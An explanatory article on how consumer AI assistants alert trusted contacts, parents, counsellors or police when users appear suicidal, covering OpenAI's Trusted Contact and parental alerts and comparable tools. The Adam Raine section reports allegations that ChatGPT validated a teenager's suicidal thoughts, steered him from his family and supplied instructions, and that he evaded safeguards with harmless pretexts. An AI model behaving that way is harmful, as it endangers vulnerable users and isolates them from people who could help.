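# Trusted contacts, guardians and third-party escalation in consumer AI assistants

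## What third-party escalation is and why chatbots adopted it

Third-party escalation means telling someone other than the user that the user may be in danger, or involving them in the situation. With consumer AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the danger is mostly suicide or self-harm, and occasionally violence against others. The provider may text a friend the user named in advance, alert a parent, bring in a crisis counsellor or call the police.

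The more familiar response is a crisis referral, in which the chatbot gives the user the details of a helpline, a professional or an emergency service, and the user decides whether to make contact. In the United States the usual referral is to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people can call or text at any hour. A referral discloses nothing to anyone else and does little harm if it is mistaken, so a provider can make referrals freely. But it depends on a person in crisis making contact, and if that person closes the chat instead, nobody else knows that anything was wrong. Escalation alerts someone else whether or not the user seeks help. However, that person learns something the user may have wanted to keep private, and a false alarm does much more harm than a mistaken referral.

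Some designs are close to the boundary between referral and escalation. In an October 2025 interview for Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described exploratory work on making it "low-friction to actually message an emergency contact or call a hotline", perhaps with a button. A button that only dials a helpline is an easier form of referral. In a warm handoff, the provider connects the user directly to a human helper, so the user is not left to make contact alone. This counts as escalation because it involves a second person, even though the user will usually have agreed to it on the spot.

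### The four recipients

A trusted contact is someone an adult user names in advance to receive an alert in a crisis. A linked guardian is a parent or guardian whose account connects to a teenager's account. The other two possible recipients are crisis counsellors and the emergency services. Police or other responders can make a welfare check, a visit to see whether a person is safe. They can also carry out an active rescue, going to someone at imminent risk without that person's consent if necessary. A person is at imminent risk when they are judged likely to suffer or cause serious physical harm very soon.

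| Recipient | Who consents | How fast they can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | The adult user, in advance | On reading the message, which may be within minutes or the next morning | Call, visit, stay with the user, ring for help; no special training or powers |
| Linked guardian | Parent and teenager, when they link accounts | On reading the message; often already in the same home | All that a friend can do, and also arrange care and make the home safer |
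| Crisis counsellor | Usually the user, at the moment of the handoff | As soon as the line connects | Listen, assess the risk, agree a plan, call emergency services |
| Emergency services | Nobody, if the risk is imminent | After dispatch, and only with a location | Find the person, make a welfare check, take the person to hospital |

The times in the table start when the recipient is notified. They leave out the time software takes to detect the crisis and, in some designs, the time for human review, in which trained staff check the flagged conversation. There is also a tradeoff between consent and force. Contacting a friend requires the user's agreement beforehand, and the friend can do little except persuade. Police can act without that agreement and can use compulsion, but they arrive knowing almost nothing about the person.

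### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to a summary by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the parents allege that the model then behind ChatGPT fostered psychological dependence in Adam, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and supplied instructions and encouragement.

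The Raines allege that ChatGPT steered Adam away from his family, the people an alert would have reached. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing with the flags. They say OpenAI could have stepped in, because it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). An amended complaint in October alleged that OpenAI had also cut safety testing short and instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when self-harm came up, Platformer reported.

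OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, that he got around its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

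The hundred referrals may help OpenAI in court, but they are also a reason to design a different safeguard. If the count is right, the company's standard safeguard worked repeatedly, yet by the family's account Adam's parents discovered the conversations only after his death. However, OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people close to him and that they ignored him. If that is true, one of those people might have missed a message from the company too, though a direct warning from a company is harder to overlook than a teenager's hint.

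In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined the case to eleven other suits and halted all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The cases then went to Judge Ethan Schulman. According to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, there were about two dozen suits in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law and its stricter standards.

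Plaintiffs have also begun to complain about the failure to escalate itself. The family in the newest of these suits, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, alleges among other things that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services when he began to express suicidal thoughts. Michigan Public (2026) reported on suits that fault OpenAI for not telling the authorities about the flagged account of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter.

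### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who was looking for work, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression, but they did not know that she was suicidal. Neither did her best friend or her human therapist. Months after her death, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with the reporter of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

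In this case too, ChatGPT recommended 988, and it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs to be connected to a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care, and that AI tools do not make that connection. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to anyone else. The family chose not to sue.

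A trusted contact seems well suited to Rottenberg's case, since she had parents, a close friend and a therapist, any of whom would presumably have acted. The main difficulty is that an adult has to name the contact, and Rottenberg had spent months keeping those people from finding out. She might not have signed up, and if she had known that an alert was possible, she might have told ChatGPT less. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thinks that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel they are a burden to others, and because the technology is free, always available and nonjudgmental. If so, part of the appeal is that nobody else hears what they say, and a design that can alert someone else may discourage some of the disclosures it relies on.

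### How many users

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

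The first figure counts people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the second counts messages, including those that only hint at them. Neither counts attempts, deaths or people at imminent risk. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The weekly figure also does not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Platformer compared it with an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

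OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

All of these figures are uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods developed, and that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of rare conversations. If the software wrongly counted one in every 1,000 users who had said nothing of the kind, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure. Missed cases would make the published rate too low, and OpenAI did not publish the error rates that outsiders would need to correct for either problem.

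Later coverage has mostly reused the same rate. NPR arrived at its August 2026 figure of more than 1.35 million people a week by applying the October 2025 percentage to a newer total of 900 million users. The increase therefore reflects ChatGPT's growth and does not show whether distress among its users had become more or less common.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that its automated grading judged the new model's behaviour compliant with company policy in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard and stated that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) nevertheless took the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The score also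 covers only the quality of the chatbot's replies, so even a perfect score would not settle whether anyone besides the user should be told about the danger.

### What changed, and when

OpenAI began to talk publicly about involving other people at the time of the Raine suit. On the day the family filed, the company published a post about making emergency services easier to reach. A week later, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it listed connections to trusted contacts among four areas of work. The company wrote that this work was already under way, which may well be so; the timing still suggests that the lawsuit hurried it along. The main changes since then at OpenAI and at Character.AI, a service for conversations with AI characters, are these:

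- 2 September 2025: OpenAI announces parental controls, with notifications to parents, for release within a month.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches the controls, as reported in Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI reports an updated default model and wider access to crisis hotlines.
- 29 October 2025: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to ABC7 Bay Area.
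- 2026: OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact, for adults.
- August 2026: OpenAI tells NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time.

Character.AI's change differs from the others because it dealt with the risk to minors by withdrawing the conversations. That leaves nothing to escalate and no chance to notice that a teenager is in trouble.

### How a chatbot differs from a therapist, a social network and a helpline

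Other services faced the same decision long before chatbots did, but their practice transfers only in part. A therapist knows the patient's name, usually has an address and a next of kin on file, and works under professional rules on when to break confidence. A chatbot conversation has no clinical relationship behind it, so there is no intake interview, diagnosis or follow-up appointment. Axios noted that ChatGPT was not bound by the reporting rules that apply to human therapists. In Rottenberg's case, the therapist who was bound by those rules did not know what was in the chat log.

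On a social network, friends can often see a worrying post and report it or call the person who wrote it. A chatbot conversation has no bystanders, so if the provider's own systems don't detect the danger, nobody will. Helpline calls are also private, but callers have chosen to ask a person for help and know roughly what to expect. Chatbot users may have come for something else, as Adam Raine did when he started using one for schoolwork.

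Even if each of those 1.2 million people a week had such a conversation on only one day, OpenAI would face about 170,000 a day on average. No provider could hand all of them to a counsellor or have staff read every conversation with care, so software has to do most of the sorting. Unlike a helpline, the software may have a record of a person's conversations going back months. Heidecke told Platformer that he wanted future models to use memory of past conversations when judging how a person is doing.

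The record often does not include the user's exact location. An account may contain only an email address and a rough location inferred from the internet connection, which could be off by a city or more. An ambulance needs an exact address, which a friend or parent usually knows.

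## Letting an adult name a trusted contact

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. An adult who uses ChatGPT can name one other adult, whom OpenAI may alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of suicide. Parents whose accounts were linked to their teenagers' accounts could already receive similar alerts. The feature works only for users who set it up, so the number of people it can protect depends mostly on enrolment.

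### How Trusted Contact works

The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company's help pages describe these steps:

1. The user opens the settings, enters the contact's name and email address, and ticks a consent box. A phone number is optional, though OpenAI recommends adding one. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.
2. OpenAI sends the contact an invitation that explains the role and gives the user's name and email address. The contact has one week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, OpenAI asks the user to choose someone else.
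3. After the contact accepts, software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern.
4. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour but does not guarantee it.
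6. If the reviewers also see a possible serious risk, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It gives the general reason for concern and leaves out the conversation itself.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user always receives a notice before a conversation goes to reviewers, so a user who has received none can assume that no conversation has been sent and no alert will follow. The user can also remove the contact at any time, but it is unclear whether doing so after the notice stops an alert that staff are already considering.

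The user can end the arrangement more easily than the contact can. A user removes the contact in the settings, and OpenAI sends that person a brief notice. A contact who has accepted must write to OpenAI's support staff, and removal may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. During that week the contact could presumably still receive an alert that they no longer feel able to answer. Someone who declines an invitation can't receive another from the same user. This protects people from repeated requests, but it also prevents a user from re-inviting a friend who declined because they mistook the first message for spam.

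Users can't edit a trusted contact's details, so if the contact's phone number changes, they have to remove the person and add them again, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. The contact then has another week to accept, and the feature is inactive until they do.

Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, not in the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities. A student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account therefore can't name a trusted contact there.

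OpenAI has also changed its description of the trigger. The launch post refers to self-harm, while the main help page now refers to suicide. Some people injure themselves without intending to die, so if the trigger changed along with the wording, the feature covers less than it did in May.

### What other assistants offer

By early December 2026, no other large consumer assistant appeared to offer adults an equivalent. Meta alerts parents about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, according to *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026). Google and Anthropic offer crisis referral. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced changes in April that give Gemini users a quicker path to crisis support. Anthropic's Claude shows a list of mental health resources to users who mention suicide or self-harm, Tech Brew (2026) reported.

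The criteria in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* already include whether a specialist mental health app lets people set up personal safety contacts. An assessor could apply the same criterion to a general-purpose chatbot.

### NPR's test

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) described an informal test of whether users learn about Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had Chatterjee's editor or several other users they asked. Megan Lim, a producer who had never used ChatGPT, then installed the app and opened an account. The app prompted Lim to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact.

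Lim next asked ChatGPT whether it had such a feature. It replied that it didn't see one for that situation and suggested Lim might be thinking of another app. After Chatterjee insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT, it agreed and explained that users have to turn it on in the settings. The mistake matters more than an ordinary wrong answer about a product because OpenAI tells users they can ask ChatGPT how to manage their trusted contact.

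Lim seems to have been speaking to ChatGPT rather than typing, which may explain the denial. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told NPR that the feature was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode but that the company was working on it. It is not clear from this whether a contact a user had already named would be alerted about a spoken conversation. Raila also said that when someone is typing and shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact.

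This was a small test, with one new account and a handful of existing users, and OpenAI may prompt other people. Still, OpenAI could have answered the doubt with figures, but Raila said only that the company had seen "good adoption". The useful figure would be the share of adult users whose contact has accepted, since an invitation alone protects nobody. Outsiders would also need the same share among users whose conversations the software flags. If 1% of users had an active contact and people at risk enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, OpenAI would have someone to alert for about 12,000 of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

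### Whether people at risk would enrol

Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's launch post. He argued that social connection protects people in distress, and that choosing someone in advance makes it easier to reach out while leaving the choice with the user. The association had worked with OpenAI on the feature, so his endorsement is not independent.

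Psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the feature for NPR and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Whiteside runs Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention non-profit that OpenAI lists among its crisis resources. Earlier in 2026, Whiteside and colleagues held focus groups with people from their peer support programme who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Participants liked the idea of choosing a trusted contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

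These groups are good evidence that some people with direct experience want a trusted contact. However, the participants had already joined a support group and knew what other people could do for them. Whiteside also reported that they wanted somebody "they could reach out to", which means the user makes the call. That is different from asking a company to call on their behalf, though they may welcome that too.

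Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone. Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so they may be reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. Lockman was not sure that software could help them overcome that reluctance, but still saw the feature as one more chance to connect people with human support.

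*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November 2026, supports Lockman's concern. It covered 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Participants could give several reasons, and 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. People who don't want to be a burden may have a suitable contact but not want to ask them. A better-designed form won't help people who have no one to name.

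Participants also ranked six replies a chatbot might give someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Participants with no such thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered resources or a human an average of 1.3 places above replies that kept the conversation going. The gap fell to 0.54 places among people with suicidal thoughts and to 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk, so the people with the most reason to want another person involved showed almost no preference for it. However, the question was hypothetical and concerned help in the moment. Someone who dislikes a sudden handoff to a stranger might still accept an arrangement with a friend.

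Other findings in the survey support contacting a friend rather than a professional. About a fifth of participants (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, said nobody could look after him if they were admitted to hospital. A message to a friend is less likely to lead to a hospital admission than a call to a clinician or the police. Participants whose chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer were also more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0). Varadarajan and colleagues found no such link for suggestions of professional or crisis support. This is a correlation, and people with close friends may have received that advice more often. But if the suggestion itself helps, ChatGPT's encouragement to call the trusted contact could help even when no alert follows.

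### Safety plans

For years, clinicians have asked suicidal patients to name people who can help them. *Safety Planning Intervention* (Stanley and Brown, 2012) describes a written plan that a clinician and patient draw up together in 20 to 45 minutes, often in an emergency department after a crisis. The plan lists, in order, warning signs, things the patient can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, and professionals to contact. It ends with ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. Non-randomised research has linked the plans, combined with follow-up calls, to less suicidal behaviour, but a guideline summarised in Guideline Central's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against them.

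The plan separates two kinds of contact that Trusted Contact combines. A friend on the distraction list provides company and need not know that anything is wrong, while a friend on the help list will hear that the patient is suicidal. Stanley and Brown warn that the same person may not suit both roles. They have the clinician ask how likely the patient is to call each person and whether that person might make the crisis worse. OpenAI's help page sensibly advises users to pick someone reachable who will respond with care, but nobody discusses the choice with them. Lockman likewise told NPR that a chatbot can't reproduce how a trained provider helps a patient decide whom to name.

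*Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2008), the version of the safety plan for American veterans, tells clinicians to list several people the patient can contact for distraction, in case the first is unavailable. Its form has three lines under each heading. A patient who can't or would rather not name a friend or relative still has a plan that lists professionals and a hotline.

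A safety plan depends on the patient to recognise the crisis, find the plan and pick up the phone. Trusted Contact can reach the friend even if the patient does none of these things.

### Telehealth intake

Therapists who work by phone or video have a problem closer to OpenAI's, because they can't see where the patient is. American practitioners commonly ask at intake for an emergency contact and permission to call that person. At the start of each session, they also confirm the patient's location and a callback number. Many look up the direct line for emergency services near the patient, because a 911 call from the therapist's office would normally reach a dispatcher in the therapist's area. If the connection drops during a crisis, the therapist can call back, call the emergency contact and send help to a known address.

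OpenAI's enrolment form asks for the contact's details but not for the user's location. A contact may know the user's home address but not where the user is during an emergency. Asking for a location at the start of every session makes sense for a weekly appointment but would be too disruptive in an app that people open many times a day. A more practical option would be for OpenAI to let users save a home address when they enrol and to release it only in an emergency. Some users would refuse, and they would have good reason to ask who else could obtain the address.

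A therapist also knows the patient and is present when the crisis happens, which helps them decide whether to call the contact. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation for the first time has neither advantage.

### The brokerage rule

The closest match in name is the "trusted contact person" in the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Since February 2018, FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult they may contact about each individual customer's account. Firms must also tell the customer in writing what they may discuss with that person, including possible financial exploitation and the customer's health. A customer who refuses to name anyone can still open an account.

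Chatbot providers have no duty to ask users for a trusted contact. The duty on financial firms is light, since FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-31* says that asking the customer will ordinarily satisfy the rule. The notice also describes methods that firms have found effective. Some require new customers either to name a contact or to state that they decline, so that nobody can skip the question. Others put a reminder on the customer's account page or set targets for staff.

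The brokerage contact has no power over the account, and the firm doesn't have to tell the contact that the customer has named them. A firm that can't reach a customer may ask the contact whether the customer is ill or has moved, whereas Trusted Contact only sends information to the contact. When a firm freezes a suspicious payment, FINRA's rules normally require it to notify the trusted contact, unless it reasonably believes that the contact is exploiting the customer.

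A regulator could extend the duty to ask for a trusted contact from brokerage firms to chatbot companies, but the two differ. Brokerage firms already verify who their customers are and expect to keep them for years, while many people use a chatbot casually. It is also easier to justify contacting someone who never agreed to the role about a suspicious bank transfer than about suicide, because the message is less intimate.

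### The choices in enrolment

Because OpenAI leaves the feature in the settings, the people who enrol have sought it out and probably understand it, but most people will never see it. Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. OpenAI could do that by asking at sign-up and making it easy to decline. If it asked every adult, an invitation to be a trusted contact would not imply that the sender was in trouble, just as people don't worry when a friend lists them as an emergency contact at the doctor's.

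Asking every user about a trusted contact would tell them from the start that software monitors their conversations and that staff may read them. Some would then say less, and they might be the people who most need the feature. Still, in a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people ranked openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted from a chatbot, ahead of crisis detection and warmth. It seems better for users to learn about the monitoring at sign-up than in the middle of a crisis.

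The main argument for setting up the feature while calm is that the contact must accept before the role takes effect. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone in distress, but if the friend takes three days to respond, the user has no trusted contact during that time. The invitation might prompt a worried phone call, which could help, but it isn't written as an alert. A third option is to set up the feature just after a crisis. Clinicians often write safety plans then, when the patient remembers what happened and has a reason to prepare. A chatbot could likewise raise the subject a few days after a flagged conversation.

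Brokerage firms don't require a trusted contact to accept the role. Doing the same here would make enrolment immediate and spare the user an awkward conversation, but I expect it would cause worse problems than it solved. A mistyped email address would send news of someone's suicidal thoughts to a stranger, and a friend with no warning might take the alert for a scam. Acceptance also lets people refuse a role they can't manage. The requirement is hard on users who fear being a burden, because they have to ask a favour before they can enrol. OpenAI tries to make asking easier by providing sample wording. In one example, the user says that a phone call would feel best and asks what kind of check-in would work for the contact.

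Allowing only one contact keeps the disclosure small and makes it clear who should respond, but the arrangement fails if that person is asleep, on a plane or no longer on speaking terms with the user. If OpenAI alerted three people at once, more people would learn something private, and each might assume that another had called. With a ranked list, OpenAI would alert the second person only if the first had not confirmed seeing the message within a set time. This would avoid most of these problems without disadvantaging users who have only one person to name, but contacts would need a way to confirm, and users would have to decide in advance how many people may know.

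OpenAI's instructions for managing a contact mention no expiry date or periodic check that the choice is still right. A contact named in 2026 could receive an alert years later, after a divorce or a quarrel. FINRA requires firms to try to update the contact when they periodically update their other customer records, and Stanley and colleagues have the clinician review the safety plan periodically and after each use. With a fixed expiry date, a user who missed the renewal message would lose protection without realising it. A yearly reminder to keep, change or remove the contact would be safer if the contact stayed in place when the user didn't answer. The contact should get a reminder too, with a link that lets them leave immediately, because a friend who has lost touch with the user is unlikely to write to a company's support desk.

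## Linking a parent or guardian to a teenager's account

Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can't use Trusted Contact, but they can link their ChatGPT accounts to a parent's or guardian's. A parent can propose the link, so a teenager who would never ask for help may still have an adult ChatGPT can alert. The alerts only work if the accounts are linked, though, and figures from social networks suggest that most families never link them.

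### How ChatGPT links accounts

Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, by text or email, and the link takes effect once the other accepts. A parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If the parents live apart, an alert may go to the parent who isn't with the teenager at the time.

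Linking the accounts turns on safety notifications and lets the parent manage part of the teenager's account. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and only the parent can turn it off. Voice mode and image generation stay available unless the parent removes them. Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times, apply only if the parent schedules them. The parent can't see the teenager's conversations or current activity, and OpenAI's support staff can't supply a transcript even after an alert.

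According to the current help page, OpenAI may use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models unless the parent turns this off. An older OpenAI page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, from about the start of August 2026, listed this setting as off by default. Parents who linked accounts that summer may want to check it.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, who loses both the alerts and control over the settings. The notice gives the parent a reason to ask what happened, though the teenager may only have wanted to escape quiet hours. Alerts can take up to a few hours to start after the accounts are linked, so a parent who links them one evening because of a new worry may get no warning that night.

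The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies both people, removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. Many people leave home at about that age, so the alerts stop just as parents begin to see less of their children. The user can then name the same parent as a trusted contact, but has to set that up separately. OpenAI could let users do this with one tap from the notice it already sends. In South Korea, where users must be 19 to use Trusted Contact, an 18-year-old may have to wait a year.

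### When ChatGPT alerts a parent

At first the alerts covered only self-harm. As with Trusted Contact, staff review each flagged conversation before any alert goes out, here looking for signs of acute distress. In its launch post, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Parents can opt out of the alerts.

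OpenAI extended its parent alerts to violence in July 2026. It now alerts the parent when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The alert comes after deactivation, when OpenAI can no longer see what the teenager might have gone on to write in that account. A conversation that worried reviewers but didn't lead them to deactivate the account would have produced no alert under this rule. OpenAI has since begun to tell parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence, but these notices have not yet reached every linked account.

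On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also announced alerts about eating disorders. These went live on 10 September, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute that the non-profit Common Sense Media released in October. Trained staff review these cases too. The alerts cover ordinary chats but not Work or Codex, ChatGPT's modes for longer tasks and programming.

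An eating disorder usually develops over weeks or months, so an alert that arrives a day late can still be useful, which is less true of suicide. Deciding when to alert a parent is probably harder than doing it in time, because many teenagers ask about diets and calories without being ill.

OpenAI automatically places teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens, but it can't link them to a parent in the same way. A teenager with no linked parent still gets the content protections and break reminders, but nobody receives an alert. Even when accounts were linked, the institute's testers often received no alert.

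### Meta AI and Instagram

In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents about their teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into its apps. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools can receive the alerts. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes an AI system that looks for conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews every flagged conversation before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still sends the alert, accepting that some will be false alarms.

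Meta first offered the alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. It was also building a way to contact emergency services about users at imminent risk.

OpenAI and Meta would both rather send a false alarm than stay silent, but OpenAI's reviewers look for acute distress or a serious concern, while Meta's reviewers alert the parent even when they are unsure. If both companies' software worked equally well, parents on Meta's system would hear about more real crises but also get more false alarms. Neither company's announcement gives the numbers needed to check this.

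Instagram already had a simpler alert for supervising parents. In February, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Instagram would notify them if their child repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. Meta sends the alert by email, text or WhatsApp as well as in the app, and by June had extended it to India, Brazil and the European Union, according to Manifest Media's *Meta expands teen safety measures across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger*.

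For searches, Meta was more worried about sending too many alerts, which it thought would make them less useful overall. The two policies are compatible because they rely on different amounts of evidence. A single search could be for a school essay or on behalf of a friend, and Instagram has little else to judge by. A conversation gives a reviewer much more evidence, so if the risk is still unclear after reading it, that doubt is a stronger reason to alert a parent.

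### Google, Character.AI and Snapchat

Google's parental tools for its Gemini assistant mainly control access. A parent must enable Gemini before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account, and Google emails the parent when the child first opens it. The parent can turn Gemini off later. At 13, or another age in some countries, the child can choose to manage the account without supervision, according to Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*. Google does not appear to alert parents when a child tells Gemini about suicidal thoughts.

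In March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, which lets a teenager send a parent a weekly email report about their activity, without chat logs (THE Journal, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). The company's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect in November 2025. Before then, it limited their chats to two hours a day, with the limit due to shrink, and announced a new system for checking ages, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, teenagers can still make videos and stories with characters, and parents can still see activity reports.

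Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval, but Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. Parents who relied on its reports will therefore need another arrangement on whatever service their teenager uses next.

Snapchat's Family Center shows parents how much time a teenager spends on the app and information about new friends, but not the content of private conversations, according to SecurityBrief's *Snapchat expands Family Centre with new teen controls* (2026). Parents can also decide whether the teenager may use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot.

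| Service | Trigger | Reviewer | Recipient | What is shared | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: self-harm, disordered eating | Serious concern in a conversation | Software, then trained staff | One linked parent or guardian | Type of concern and sources of support; no transcript | Parent can opt out; either person can unlink |
| ChatGPT: violence | Account closure; for some accounts, also a suspension or ended conversation | Varies with the type of case | One linked parent or guardian | Type of concern and action taken; no transcript | Either person, by unlinking |
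| Meta AI | Possible risk of suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous cases | Software, then a person in every case | Parent supervising on Instagram | Warning of possible risk, with expert advice | Ends if supervision ends |
| Instagram search | Repeated searches within a short time | No human review announced | Parent supervising on Instagram | Warning about the searches | Ends if supervision ends |
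| Gemini, under 13 | Child's first use | None | Parent managing the account | Notice that the child has started using Gemini | Parent can block Gemini; child can end supervision at 13 |
| Character.AI | Weekly report | None | Parent whose email address the teenager gives | Activity and time spent; no transcript | Teenager decides whether to share |
| Snapchat | None; parent opens the tool | None | Linked parent | Time spent and new friends; no private messages | Ends if the accounts unlink |

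Only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Instagram search alert parents about a crisis. The other tools show parents that a child uses a service, or how much, so parents have to work out for themselves whether anything is wrong.

### Alerts, summaries or transcripts

If a linked account only sends alerts, the parent learns nothing until the provider believes there is a serious problem. This protects the privacy of a teenager who asks a chatbot about sex, friends or an argument at home. But the parent depends entirely on the provider to detect a crisis. If the software misses one, the parent gets no alert and may take that to mean all is well.

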